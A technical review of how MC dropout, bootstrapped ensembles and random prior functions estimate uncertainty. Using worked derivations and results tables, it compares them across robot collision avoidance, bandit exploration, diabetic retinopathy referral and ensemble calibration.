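The recent method most similar to the 2017 one controls an electricity network. Zhang (2026), in *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation*, describes an algorithm with several critics, each sampled with several dropout masks. Each critic predicts a distribution of future returns under each mask. The width of these distributions represents aleatoric uncertainty, such as that caused by changes in sunshine and demand, and the distances between them represent epistemic uncertainty.

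During training, the epistemic part of the uncertainty encourages the controller to try unfamiliar actions, much as the negative variance weight did for the pedestrian-avoiding robot. In operation, a slower, conservative optimisation program takes over when the epistemic part exceeds a threshold. Lütjens and colleagues had rejected that kind of switch for vehicles because it could unsettle passengers, but a power network carries none and can fall back on a conventional method.

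*SAFE-CHEM* (2026) describes a laboratory robot that switches between control policies according to the variance of an ensemble without dropout. In *Active Learning for Optimal Experimental Design* (2026), a building's control system instead picks the input with the highest MC dropout variance, to learn as much as possible about how the building responds.

Decisions based on disagreement between predictions are not always better than decisions based on a simpler signal. *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy* (2026) compares several scores for deciding whether a robot should act or ask for help. On one dataset, decisions based on MC dropout matched those based on the entropy of a single network's output 98.1% of the time, and decisions based on three networks matched the single-network decisions 99.5% of the time. Collision rates were also very similar for MC dropout and single-network scores.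 However, these comparisons cover conditions in which the model was competent, and the main reason to measure disagreement is to handle unfamiliar conditions.

Penalising disagreement can even be harmful if the disagreement is about the wrong quantity. Wang (2026), in *Learning from World Feedback*, simulated a robot among eight static and four moving obstacles. The planner penalised disagreement among networks that predicted the robot's next state. Raising the penalty from zero to its highest value increased the share of runs ending in a collision from 26% to 34%. Replacing the disagreement with the output of a small network trained on collision labels reduced the share to 14%.

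With 200 runs per setting, the increase is less than two standard errors, assuming the runs are independent, so it is weaker evidence than the fall to 14%. Wang explains that the networks disagreed where motion was hard to predict, which correlated only weakly (0.11) with how close the robot was to an obstacle. Avoiding unpredictable places pushed the robot into predictable ones that were sometimes closer to obstacles.

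Kahn and colleagues and Lütjens and colleagues used networks that predicted collisions directly, so any disagreement among the predictions was about the risk of collision. Wang did not test disagreement among several collision predictors.

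## Objections to dropout and the bootstrap as measures of belief, from 2018

A Bayesian belief starts from a prior, set before any data are seen, and narrows as data accumulate. In *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer argue that the spread of dropout predictions does not narrow as it should, and that the bootstrap has no prior. They were mainly concerned with exploration, but both faults also matter for a robot that uses the spread of predictions to choose its speed.

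### Dropout and repeated data

Their Lemma 1 is about networks with a fixed dropout rate. Training looks for the weights θ that minimise

J(θ) = (1/N) Σₙ E[L(xₙ, yₙ; θ, z)] + R(θ)

where L is the loss on one example, E is the average over random masks z, and R is a penalty on the weights. According to the lemma, copying the whole dataset any number of times leaves the distribution of dropout predictions unchanged.

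With k copies of the data, every term appears k times in the sum, and the number of examples is kN instead of N. The factors of k cancel, so J is unchanged and the same weights minimise it. The masks also have the same distribution, because the dropout rate is fixed. The predictions depend only on the weights and the masks, so their distribution does not change.

Osband and colleagues call the lemma "somewhat contrived", and copying a dataset should not make anyone more certain. But new observations can produce the same dataset that copying would. Suppose a robot faces the same scene 100 times and collides 30 times, then continues until it has collided 300 times in 1,000 runs. The larger dataset is equivalent to ten copies of the smaller one, but the standard error of the collision rate should fall from 0.046 to 0.014 because the added runs are new observations. A bootstrap would show this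 fall, while dropout with a fixed rate and penalty would give the same spread for both datasets.

The bootstrap has the opposite weakness: as with the subsequences from one run, it narrows even when the copies carry no new information.

The lemma assumes that the penalty R does not depend on N. The formula that Gal and Ghahramani derived makes weight decay weaker as N grows, so the lemma does not strictly apply to anyone who follows it. A simple example from the 2018 paper's appendix shows why weaker weight decay is not enough. A network with no input estimates the average of some labels as the sum of d weights, and drops each weight with probability r. By symmetry, training makes all the weights equal to some number θ. The predictions then have a mean of d(1 − r)θ and a standard deviation of θ√(d·r(1 − r)), so the standard deviation as a fraction of the mean is

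√( r / (d(1 − r)) )

Weight decay affects θ, but θ cancels out of the ratio of the spread to the mean. The ratio also doesn't depend on the amount of data or the noise in the labels. With 40 weights, the spread is always 16% of the mean at a dropout rate of 0.5, and 3.6% at a rate of 0.05. *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout* (2020) analyses a similar network and also finds that the variance depends on the dropout rate, the network's size and the squared average of the labels. If half the labels are +1 and half are −1, the best weights are all zero, so the spread is zero however many labels there are.

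### What this means for a decision-maker

Thompson sampling is a common way to act on a belief. The decision-maker draws one prediction at random from the belief and takes the action that looks best under that prediction. As the belief narrows, poor actions become rarer.

Osband and colleagues consider a repeated choice between two options, one of which pays out with probability 0.5 and the other with a slightly higher probability. With a good approximation to the posterior, the total loss from choosing the worse option grows roughly as the logarithm of the number of rounds. They prove that with dropout at a fixed rate, the loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

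The lower bound on the loss is very small, but we can estimate the loss itself in the linear example. Suppose the payout probabilities are 0.5 and 0.6, a separate set of 40 weights estimates each one, and the dropout rate is 0.5. Even if the observed averages are exactly right, the two estimates have standard deviations of about 0.08 and 0.09, so a random draw ranks the worse option higher about one time in five. This would still be true after a million rounds. At a dropout rate of 0.05, it happens about one time in 5,000. A low rate therefore makes the problem much smaller, but it also makes the spread too narrow when there is little data.

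Real networks have several layers and unequal weights, so Osband and colleagues also trained a network with two hidden layers of 20 ReLU units on growing amounts of data. The dropout spread did not converge, while the spread of a bootstrapped ensemble behaved much more reasonably.

*Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* (2021) suggests understanding the fault by treating the masks as part of the model, with a prior that favours switching units off. On this view, MC dropout draws its masks from that prior and never updates it, while the weights get only a single best value.

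### Tuning the dropout rate to the data

The natural reply is that the dropout rate should not be fixed. Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017) had already written in *Concrete Dropout* that the rate must fall towards zero as data accumulate, and they thank Osband for discussions that led to their work. They learn the rate together with the weights, because searching for a good rate by hand means training many networks, and a robot that keeps collecting data would have to repeat the search as its data grew.

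The part of their objective that matters for the rate r in a layer of K units is

average loss − (K/N) · H(r)

Here H(r) is the same entropy function as for predictions, but with natural logarithms. It is largest at r = 0.5, so the second term pushes the rate up towards that value. The loss pushes the rate down because random masks make the predictions worse. As N grows, the second term shrinks and the rate falls. Large networks keep higher rates because K multiplies the entropy.

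Gradient descent cannot adjust a rate through masks that are either 0 or 1, because a small change in r usually leaves the mask as it was. Gal and colleagues replace each hard choice with

z̃ = sigmoid( [log(r/(1 − r)) + log(u/(1 − u))] / t )

where u is a random number between 0 and 1 and t is a small constant, 0.1 in their code. A value of z̃ near 1 drops the unit, and a value near 0 keeps it. At a rate of 0.2, u = 0.5 gives z̃ ≈ 0.000001 and u = 0.85 gives z̃ ≈ 0.97. The result is almost a hard choice, but it changes smoothly with r.

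They tested this on points scattered around a straight line. The learned dropout rates were close to 0.5 with 10 points and between 0.2 and 0.4 with 10,000, and the epistemic uncertainty fell as well. In a task where a program learns to balance a pole on a cart, the rates and the uncertainty also fell from one attempt to the next. The program earned the same reward as with a fixed rate of 0.1, so the benefit was not having to search for a rate.

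Osband and colleagues answer that this improves the approximation in the long run but gives no guarantee on how fast it improves or how large its error is. We can check the size of the error in the linear example by minimising the objective above for 40 weights and labels with a mean and standard deviation of 1 (leaving out weight decay, which has almost no effect here):

| Number of labels | Learned dropout rate | Dropout standard deviation | Correct standard deviation |
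|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.47 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.032 |
| 10,000 | 0.034 | 0.030 | 0.010 |
| 100,000 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.0032 |

The learned dropout rate stays too high for a long time and then collapses. A correct spread requires the rate to fall roughly in proportion to 1/N, but the objective eventually makes it fall exponentially. Deeper networks may behave differently, but the example shows that a falling rate can still be far from the correct rate.

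Results on real data are also mixed. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022), a doctoral thesis, reports that the mutual information from MC dropout fell within a narrow range. Such values can be enough to pick the most uncertain example from a set, which requires only a ranking, but a planner that weighs uncertainty against speed needs their absolute size. In McAllister and colleagues' car experiment, MC dropout with a learned dropout rate averted fewer crashes than a bootstrapped ensemble at every level of autonomy.

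### What resampling cannot add

The objection to the bootstrap is that it can miss uncertainty when all the observed labels are the same. If every reward so far has been zero, every bootstrap sample contains only zeros, and every network can fit its sample perfectly by predicting zero everywhere. If they all do this, their predictions are identical and give the agent no reason to explore.

Osband and colleagues illustrate this with 11 evenly spaced points between −1 and 1, all labelled 0 except the right-hand endpoint, which is labelled 5. An ensemble trained on the full dataset fitted the points exactly and showed almost no uncertainty anywhere. A bootstrapped ensemble showed high uncertainty to the right of the data, because about 35% of bootstrap samples leave out the point labelled 5. To the left, where all the nearby labels are 0, it predicted 0 with almost no uncertainty.

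The same reasoning should apply to a robot that has made only safe runs, although this is an inference from the reward example that Osband and colleagues did not test. If none of 100 runs ended in a collision, every bootstrap sample gives a collision rate of 0, so the estimated standard error is also 0. Yet a true rate of 3% would produce 100 safe runs in a row about 5% of the time. A Bayesian who began by treating all collision rates as equally likely would now expect a rate of about 1%. Resampling the safe runs cannot produce this remaining doubt, because it comes from the prior.

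False certainty makes a program miss a reward in the exploration problem, but here it would make the robot drive fast. Kahn and colleagues partly avoided this because their robots crashed during training. However, a dataset can include crashes into pillars and still have only safe labels for doorways.

The random starting weights may still make the networks' predictions differ at inputs away from the data, but in the 11-point example the differences were too small to matter.

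### Random prior functions

The remedy is to give each network a source of variation that the data do not supply. Osband and colleagues add a second network, with random weights that never change, to the output of each trained one:

1. Give network k random starting weights.
2. Make a perturbed copy of the data, by bootstrap sampling or by adding random noise to the labels.
3. Draw a prior function pₖ, for example a network with random weights, and fix it.
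4. Train the network fₖ so that the sum fₖ + pₖ fits the perturbed data.
5. Repeat for all K networks and use the sums as the ensemble's predictions.

Suppose the label at a familiar input is 0, and two prior functions have the values 0.8 and −0.3 there. The trained networks learn to output −0.8 and 0.3, so both sums are 0. At an unfamiliar input, the prior functions might be 1.5 and −0.9 and the trained networks −0.6 and 0.2. The sums are then 0.9 and −0.7, so the ensemble members disagree even though every training label was 0.

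For linear models with Gaussian noise, the method gives exact samples from the Bayesian posterior. The simplest case is to estimate one unknown number from n noisy labels. Let the prior for the number have mean 0 and variance σ₀², let the noise have variance σ², and write k for σ²/σ₀². To draw one sample:

- Add fresh noise with variance σ² to every label, and call the new average ỹ.
- Draw a value a from the prior.
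- Find the correction c that minimises the sum of squared differences between the noisy labels and a + c, plus k·c².

Setting the derivative to zero gives c = n(ỹ − a)/(n + k), so the sample is

a + c = (nỹ + ka) / (n + k)

If the original labels average ȳ, the mean of this sample is nȳ/(n + k). Its variance is (nσ² + k²σ₀²)/(n + k)², which simplifies to σ²/(n + k) because kσ₀² = σ². These are the mean and variance of the exact posterior. With no labels the variance is σ₀², and it falls steadily as n grows, unlike the variance under dropout.

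The result is exact only if the added noise is the right size. If we use the bootstrap instead and all the labels are zero, resampling adds no variance, and only the prior's share is left. With σ² = σ₀² = 1 and four labels, the variance is then 0.04 instead of the correct 0.2. Adding prior functions therefore increases a bootstrapped ensemble's uncertainty, but can still leave it too low.

### Tests of prior functions

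Osband and colleagues added prior functions to bootstrapped DQN and tested it on a grid of N × N squares. The program starts in the top left corner and falls one row per step, moving left or right. It has two actions, and the one that moves it right varies at random from square to square. Each move to the right carries a penalty of 0.01/N, and the only reward is 1, at the far right. Only one sequence of actions gives a positive total, so a program that tries actions at random needs about 2^N attempts, or roughly 10¹⁸ for N = 60.

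The researchers compared three versions with 20 networks each, on grids up to size N = 60. All three did much better than random exploration, but only the version with prior functions scaled to large grids. Its learning time grew roughly as N³. Another version penalised weights for moving away from their random starting values. This method is also exact for linear models, but the penalty made little difference. The researchers suggest that in a large network a penalty on the weights has little control over the output, whereas a prior function acts on the output directly. Dropout did not scale to large grids either, even after they tuned its rate (the best was 0.9) and how often it drew new masks.

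Prior functions work here because they give some networks an optimistic estimate for squares the program has not reached, which outweighs the small penalties on the way. In a harder task, swinging a pole upright from a hanging position with a penalty for every push, only the version with prior functions earned a positive reward. If the prior functions were too small, the program ended up standing still, and if they were large, it took longer to learn.

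The size of the uncertainty therefore depends on a choice made before training. *A Planning Framework for Adaptive Labeling* (2025) uses 100 bootstrapped networks with prior functions. It multiplies each prior function by a constant, the prior scale, and a larger constant means more uncertainty. Young shows that even an ensemble without prior functions depends on a constant of this kind, the scale of the starting weights. In his example, the variance away from the data is proportional to the square of that scale, and equals the true epistemic variance only if the scale matches the prior's.

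The kind of random prior function also affects the uncertainty estimates. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) reports that uncertainty still collapsed between clusters of training data when the prior functions were random ReLU networks, the usual choice, but grew with distance from the data when they were built from random waves (Fourier features).

### A comparison on hard exploration

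Osband and colleagues chose problems that require exploration, and they were testing their own method. In *Deep Bayesian Bandits Showdown*, Riquelme, Tucker and Snoek (2018) compared many methods, including dropout and bootstrapping but not prior functions, on a wider range of problems. In each problem, a program repeatedly receives some information, picks one of several actions and sees only that action's reward. For example, it receives a mushroom's features and picks whether to eat it.

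They also designed an artificial problem, the wheel, to make exploration hard. Each step presents a random point in a disc of radius 1. A safe action gives a reward of 1.2 on average, and four others usually give 1.0. If the point lies outside an inner circle of radius δ, one of the four gives 50 instead, and the point's quadrant determines which one. With δ = 0.95, fewer than 10% of points lie outside the circle.

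The table shows the loss compared with always choosing the best action, as a percentage of the loss from random choices. All four methods use their default settings:

| Method | Mushrooms | Space shuttle data | Forest types | Share portfolios | Wheel, δ = 0.5 | Wheel, δ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network, no exploration | 6.7 | 2.9 | 27.7 | 12.7 | 25 | 105 |
| Bootstrapped ensemble | 5.6 | 0.7 | 26.2 | 9.2 | 6 | 103 |
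| Dropout | 5.6 | 2.4 | 30.7 | 17.6 | 44 | 108 |
| Bayesian regression on a network's last layer | 2.2 | 0.9 | 29.9 | 11.4 | 1 | 11 |

Bootstrapping reduced the loss on all four real datasets, and dropout reduced it on two. On the difficult wheel, both did slightly worse than choosing at random. Tuning the settings on the mushroom data reduced the loss there to about 63% for either method, compared with 10% for the last method with the same kind of tuning.

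Riquelme and colleagues suggest that the bootstrapped networks mostly agreed because the large reward is rare, and that the program got stuck on the safe action. A short calculation supports this. Every program began by trying each action three times. Each try of one of the four risky actions has a 2.4% chance of earning 50, so the chance that all 12 tries miss it is about three in four. When that happens, the networks have only rewards near 1.0 and 1.2 to learn from, and no bootstrap sample can contain a reward of 50.

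The method in the last row uses a network to turn the input into useful features, then applies exact Bayesian linear regression to them. The regression has an explicit prior, which probably helps on the wheel. Riquelme and colleagues put more emphasis on separating the uncertainty estimate from the training of the features, so that incomplete training does less harm.

The comparison is weaker evidence about dropout than about the bootstrap. Riquelme and colleagues did not test a network that used dropout only in training, so dropout's gains may come from better training rather than better exploration.

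### Uncertainty between clusters of data

Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019) prove in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* that, for some networks, dropout cannot give high uncertainty in a gap between two regions where its uncertainty is low. The theorem applies to fully connected networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, when dropout acts on the hidden units but not on the inputs. The variance of the output is then a convex function of the input, so at any point on a straight line between two inputs, it is no higher than the larger of the variances at those two inputs.

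The proof is short. Let hidden unit i have the value hᵢ(x) for input x, and let wᵢ be the weight that connects it to the output. Dropout switches each unit off independently with probability r, so the variance is

Var(x) = r(1 − r) Σᵢ wᵢ² hᵢ(x)²

Each hᵢ is zero on one side of a boundary and rises in a straight line on the other. Its square is zero and then a rising parabola, which is convex, and so is any sum of these squares with positive weights. No choice of weights, dropout rate or training procedure can change this. In tests with two clusters of points, exact Bayesian inference gave higher uncertainty in the gap between them, so the limit comes from dropout, not the network.

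With two or more hidden layers, the limit disappears in principle. Foong and colleagues prove that some network of this kind can come arbitrarily close to any continuous mean and variance over a bounded region, at any dropout rate strictly between 0 and 1. But training did not produce such networks. The dropout standard deviation between the clusters was often about ten times too small, and adding layers did not help. When the researchers started from networks that already had the right uncertainty there, training removed it.

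They then used the variance to choose which data to label. The data described the propulsion system of a ship, and each method started with five labelled points and added 50 more. The error on test data was:

| Hidden layers | Dropout, most uncertain points | Dropout, random points | Exact inference, most uncertain points | Exact inference, random points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
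| 2 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.05 | 0.16 |

In a network with one hidden layer, picking the points with the highest dropout variance led to three times the error of picking points at random. Foong and colleagues attribute this to the variance staying high in clusters that the method had already sampled heavily, so that it kept returning to them. This resembles the fault in Lemma 1, but it occurred here with data that were not exact copies.

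The theorem does not cover the network of Kahn and colleagues, which had two hidden layers, or the recurrent networks of Lütjens and colleagues. The experiments with deeper networks are more relevant, but they used small regression datasets. For camera images, with hundreds of pixels, it is less clear which inputs lie between others.

### Which objections survive in the combination

The total variance of a dropout ensemble is the variance between its networks, V, plus the average dropout variance within them, W. The objections affect V and W differently.

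Lemma 1 applies to W, the variance from dropout. As data accumulate, V, the variance from the ensemble, falls, but W need not. Suppose V is 1 and W is 0.25, and a hundred times as much data reduces V to 0.01 but leaves W unchanged. The total variance falls from 1.25 to 0.26, and dropout then accounts for 96% of it. The standard deviation falls by only about half, from 1.12 to 0.51, whereas the ensemble's alone would fall tenfold. For a robot, this error is on the safe side, because it makes the robot move more slowly than it needs to. The dropout rate of 0.05 on the physical robots probably kept W small, and a learned rate could reduce it over time.

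The limit on uncertainty between clusters also applies only to W. In an ensemble of networks with one hidden layer, W is convex because it is an average of convex functions, so any rise in uncertainty between clusters has to come from V. The theorem doesn't restrict V, and the means of separately trained networks can differ there.

The missing prior affects both the bootstrap and dropout. When every label is "no collision", resampling adds nothing to V, so V comes only from the random starting weights and the order of training. Dropout does not make up for this, because it perturbs networks that have all learned the same answer. In the linear example with 40 weights and a dropout rate of 0.05, a mean logit of −8 has a dropout standard deviation of only 0.29. Adding two standard deviations raises the collision probability from 0.0003 to 0.0006, which would not slow the robot noticeably. This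 is the most serious of the three objections for collision avoidance, because the uncertainty estimate is too low where the robot has never had an accident. Prior functions address the problem directly and need no extra training runs, and researchers tested them together with bootstrapping in 2022.

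## What dropout adds to an ensemble, from 2019 to 2025

Filos, Farquhar and colleagues (2019), in *A Systematic Comparison of Bayesian Deep Learning Robustness in Diabetic Retinopathy Tasks*, tested a single network, MC dropout, a deep ensemble and a dropout ensemble on photographs of the retina, to decide which patients to refer to a doctor. The 2017 and 2018 robot experiments lacked a comparison like this.

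### Referring uncertain cases

Diabetes can damage the retina, and this damage, called diabetic retinopathy, can lead to blindness. Specialists had graded 35,126 training images on a five-point scale, and the networks learned to separate the three more serious grades from the other two. About one image in five had one of those three grades. Filos and colleagues set aside a fifth of the training images for validation and had another 53,576 images for testing.

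They imagined a clinic in which the network handles the cases it is certain about and a doctor sees the rest. To measure how well a method would work there, they did the following:

1. Compute the average predicted probability p̄ for every test image, and its predictive entropy.
2. Sort the images by entropy.
3. Refer the most uncertain images, for example half of them, to a doctor.
4. Measure the accuracy on the images that remain.
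5. Repeat for other referral rates.

A referral curve plots accuracy against the share of cases kept rather than sent to a doctor. If the referrals are random, the curve is flat, because the remaining cases are no easier than the full set. If uncertain predictions tend to be wrong, referring the most uncertain cases first raises accuracy on the rest as more cases go to the doctor.

With two classes, the entropy depends only on how far the average p̄ is from 0.5, so disagreement between masks or networks affects the order of referral only by moving that average. Suppose a network with dropout off outputs 0.05 for each of two images. With dropout on, its outputs for the first image stay between 0.04 and 0.06, while its outputs for the second are mostly near 0.02 but sometimes near 0.9, with an average of 0.25. MC dropout would refer the second image first, whereas the network without dropout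 would rank the two equally.

The dropout rate was 0.2, and MC dropout used 100 passes. The researchers tested each method on images like those in training and on images from India, which came from different patients and different cameras. The table shows the accuracy in per cent:

| Method | Familiar, all kept | Familiar, half kept | India, all kept | India, half kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network, dropout off | 84.2 | 86.1 | 76.5 | 77.5 |
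| One network, MC dropout | 84.5 | 91.3 | 78.6 | 84.1 |
| Deep ensemble | 84.6 | 89.9 | 78.8 | 84.3 |
| Dropout ensemble | 85.3 | 92.4 | 79.4 | 87.1 |

When no cases are referred, the four methods are about equally accurate, and not much better than labelling every familiar image healthy, which would give 80.8%. The differences appear when half the cases go to a doctor. We can calculate from the table the share of its errors that each method referred. Random referral would give 50%. On familiar images, the share was 56% for the network without dropout, 67% for the deep ensemble, 72% for MC dropout and 74% for the dropout ensemble. On the Indian images, the shares were 52%, 63%, 63% and 69%, in the same order.

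Both single-network rows use the same trained weights, so they benefit equally from dropout during training. The gain from 86.1% to 91.3% therefore comes from averaging over masks at test time.

The evidence that an ensemble of dropout networks is better than a single one is weaker. On familiar images, the dropout ensemble leads MC dropout by 1.1 points. The standard errors of the two results are 0.9 and 0.7, so if the results are independent, the difference is only about one standard error. It leads the deep ensemble by 2.5 points, or about two standard errors. On the Indian images, it leads MC dropout by about 1.5 standard errors and the deep ensemble by almost two. It comes first in every column, which makes pure chance less likely, but the columns are not independent evidence because they share the same networks.

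Two details limit what the result implies for the 2017 method. The networks differed only in their random seeds, with no bootstrap, so the experiment tested dropout and separate training but not resampling. Filos and colleagues also trained nine networks for each method but do not state how many each ensemble contained, and ensemble size turned out to matter.

### The successor benchmark

Band, Rudner and colleagues extended the comparison in *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks* (2022). Several researchers worked on both studies. The new networks had about ten times as many weights as the earlier ones. Each ensemble had three members, and each dropout network made five passes. The team tried at least 32 combinations of settings for each method, then retrained the best one with six random seeds.

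They kept the test on Indian images and added one on severe disease. For the new test, they removed all images with the two most serious grades from the training data and tested the networks on those images alone. Every image in this test shows the disease, so accuracy is the share of cases the networks recognised.

The table gives the accuracy in per cent, first with all cases kept and then with half of them referred:

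| Method | Familiar images | Images from India | Severe cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 88.6 → 95.9 | 86.2 → 87.6 | 74.4 → 93.2 |
| One network, MC dropout | 90.9 → 97.4 | 86.8 → 88.1 | 86.4 → 99.5 |
| Deep ensemble | 90.3 → 97.2 | 87.5 → 92.4 | 74.5 → 89.8 |
| Dropout ensemble | 91.6 → 97.8 | 87.6 → 88.0 | 87.4 → 99.4 |

On familiar images, the methods ranked in the same order as in 2019, but the margins were much smaller. This time the standard errors were 0.1 or less for all but the single network. Referring half the cases caught 82% of the single network's errors, 86% of the deep ensemble's and 87% of the dropout ensemble's. Most of the dropout ensemble's advantage therefore existed before any referral. In 2019, the uncertainty estimates of the network without dropout had been unusually poor at ranking its mistakes.

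The ranking reversed on the Indian images. The dropout ensemble referred 52% of its errors, hardly more than random referral would have, while the deep ensemble referred 70%. Yet the dropout ensemble had the lower average cross-entropy loss on the same images (0.92 compared with 1.60), so its probabilities were better on average even though it was worse at identifying its own errors.

Band and colleagues warn that a common measure of diagnostic quality would miss this failure. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Before any cases were referred, the dropout ensemble's AUC was 94.1% on the Indian images and 92.5% on familiar ones, so a clinic that checked only this number would expect the system to work well in India. After the most uncertain half of the cases were referred, the AUC on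 the Indian images fell to 86.8%.

They also checked whether a different mix of disease grades explained the poor referrals. When they resampled the Indian images to match the grades in the familiar set, the ranking of the methods hardly changed. They suspect that differences in the equipment or the patients explain the poor referrals.

Dropout greatly improved the recognition of severe cases. With half the cases referred, the dropout ensemble recognised 99.4% of the severe cases it kept, compared with 89.8% for the deep ensemble, but MC dropout on one network did equally well. When the researchers tried four levels of smoothing on the images beforehand, the dropout ensemble scored at least 99.4% at every level, while the deep ensemble scored between 82.4% and 94.0%.

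Before any referral, the dropout ensemble already recognised 87.4% of severe cases, compared with 74.5% for the deep ensemble, so better uncertainty estimates may not be the main cause of its advantage. The deep ensemble's members were trained with weight decay but apparently without dropout. Unlike the single-network comparison of 2019, this experiment therefore mixes the effect of dropout in training with its effect at test time.

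The choice of settings mattered almost as much as the choice of method. In the results so far, Band and colleagues had chosen each method's settings, including the dropout rate, by its performance on familiar images. They then repeated the selection with some unfamiliar images in the validation set, which they used only to compare settings and never for training. The next table shows the accuracy averaged over all referral rates:

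| Test images | Method | Settings chosen on familiar images | Settings chosen on both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Deep ensemble | 91.0 | 90.7 |
| India | Dropout ensemble | 89.0 | 91.1 |
| Severe cases | Deep ensemble | 89.3 | 95.6 |
| Severe cases | Dropout ensemble | 97.3 | 98.1 |

With 733 Indian images for validation, the dropout ensemble matched the deep ensemble in India. The deep ensemble closed most of the gap on severe cases. Both large differences between the methods therefore depended partly on settings chosen without knowledge of the new conditions. A hospital can collect a few hundred images before using a system in another country, but this isn't possible for a robot that may meet any kind of new obstacle.

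### Ensembles of up to 20 networks

In *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles*, Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues (2025) examined whether the benefit persists as the ensemble grows beyond three networks. A plain ensemble approximates the Bayesian posterior with a few isolated sets of weights, one per network. Replacing each set with many nearby sets that also fit the data seems a natural improvement, and dropout masks are one way to produce them.

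Their main experiments used methods that add the cloud after training. One, the Laplace approximation, fits a bell curve to the last layer's weights that is wide in directions where changing the weights barely affects the loss. Another, SWAG, continues training for a while and fits a bell curve to the weights it passes through. With the Laplace approximation, the plain and enriched ensembles contain the same trained networks, so any difference between them comes from the cloud.

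Jordahn and colleagues trained 30 networks for each task and combined them at random into ensembles of 2, 5, 10 and 20. The tasks were to classify photographs from the datasets CIFAR-10 (with a smaller and a larger network) and the 100-class CIFAR-100, judge whether sentences in SST-2 are positive or negative, and predict the energy of molecules in QM9. The main measure was the log-likelihood on test data that resembled the training data.

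They ranked five methods from 1 (best) to 5 by this measure and averaged the ranks over the tasks. Single networks without a cloud averaged 4.6. Plain ensembles improved to 4.1 with two members, 2.7 with five, and 2.2 with ten or twenty, the best average of the five methods at those two sizes. SWAG worsened from 1.4 with one network to 3.1 with twenty.

Dropout's effect is harder to isolate because dropout also changes how the networks train, so Jordahn and colleagues report it separately, in their appendices. They chose the dropout rate for each task by its performance on validation data. The table shows the log-likelihood with dropout minus the log-likelihood without it, so negative numbers mean that the plain ensemble was better.

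| Task | 1 network | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, smaller network | 0.041 | 0.013 | −0.001 | −0.006 | −0.008 |
| CIFAR-10, larger network | 0.062 | 0.023 | 0.006 | 0.000 | −0.004 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.080 | 0.019 | −0.021 | −0.037 | −0.042 |
| SST-2 | 0.008 | 0.006 | 0.009 | 0.008 | 0.007 |
| QM9 | 0.074 | 0.061 | 0.046 | 0.047 | 0.039 |

On CIFAR-100, dropout raised the typical probability given to the correct class by about 8% for a single network but lowered it by about 4% for an ensemble of 20. Dropout no longer helped in ensembles of five on CIFAR-100 or with the smaller CIFAR-10 network, or in ensembles of ten with the larger CIFAR-10 network. The reported standard errors are much smaller than most of these differences, but they are somewhat too small for the largest ensembles, because any two ensembles of 20 drawn from the same 30 networks share at least ten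 members.

SST-2 and QM9 are exceptions where dropout still helped with 20 networks. Jordahn and colleagues suggest that it helped by regularising training better, not through the variation between masks. The SST-2 networks started from random weights, without the usual pretraining on other text, and overfitted easily. The plain SST-2 networks also trained with dropout, but at a fixed rate of 0.5, while the researchers searched rates up to 0.9 for the dropout ensembles.

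One could test this explanation by training an ensemble with dropout and then switching dropout off for predictions. Jordahn and colleagues ran a similar control for SWAG, using only the centre of each cloud of weights. In ensembles of 20, the centres alone had a higher log-likelihood than the full clouds on three of the five tasks. Part of SWAG's benefit therefore came from moving each network to a better set of weights, and the same could be true of dropout.

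### How calibrated networks can form an underconfident ensemble

Surprisingly, a more detailed approximation to the posterior gave worse predictions. Jordahn and colleagues ruled out two simple explanations. Drawing more samples from the approximate posterior did not help, because the results had levelled off by 200 samples per prediction. Weighting the networks unequally in the average did not help either, because the best weights were almost exactly equal.

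One of the remaining explanations concerns calibration. The researchers tuned the clouds to make each network's own predictions as good as possible, and they cite a 2021 paper by Xixin Wu and Mark Gales, which observed that an ensemble of calibrated networks can be underconfident.

The reason takes only a few steps. Call the probability of the predicted class the confidence. For a calibrated network, average confidence equals accuracy. When we average several networks' probabilities, the highest class probability in the average cannot exceed the average of the networks' individual confidences, and it is lower whenever they prefer different classes. Meanwhile, averaging usually makes the predictions more accurate. This gives

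confidence of the ensemble ≤ average confidence of its networks = average accuracy of its networks ≤ accuracy of the ensemble

so the ensemble's confidence is too low unless both inequalities are equalities.

A small calculation shows how large the effect can be. Suppose there are two equally common classes, and three networks that are each right 80% of the time and make their errors independently. Their average then favours the right class 89.6% of the time. The table compares networks that always give their preferred class a probability of 0.8, which is calibrated, with networks that give it 0.9 or 0.99:

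| Each network's confidence | Log-likelihood, one network | Log-likelihood, three networks | Average confidence, three networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | −0.50 | −0.41 | 0.70 |
| 0.9 | −0.54 | −0.34 | 0.77 |
| 0.99 | −0.93 | −0.30 | 0.83 |

The calibrated network is the best on its own but makes the worst ensemble. When networks disagree, averaging their predictions lowers the confidence. This roughly corrects overconfident networks, but it makes an ensemble of calibrated networks underconfident. The effect is smaller in practice because real networks make many of the same errors.

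Averaging over dropout masks pulls a network's probabilities away from 0 and 1, which usually helps an overconfident network. Averaging over the networks in an ensemble has a similar effect, and the two together can overcorrect. Jordahn and colleagues' results on CIFAR-100 fit this account. They measured the expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy. For a single network, it was 0.066 without dropout and 0.018 with it. With two networks, dropout increased the error from 0.019 to 0.032, and with 20 networks, from 0.049 to 0.068. The measure does not show whether confidence is too high or too low, but without dropout the error fell and then rose as networks were added, as one would expect if overconfidence turned into underconfidence.

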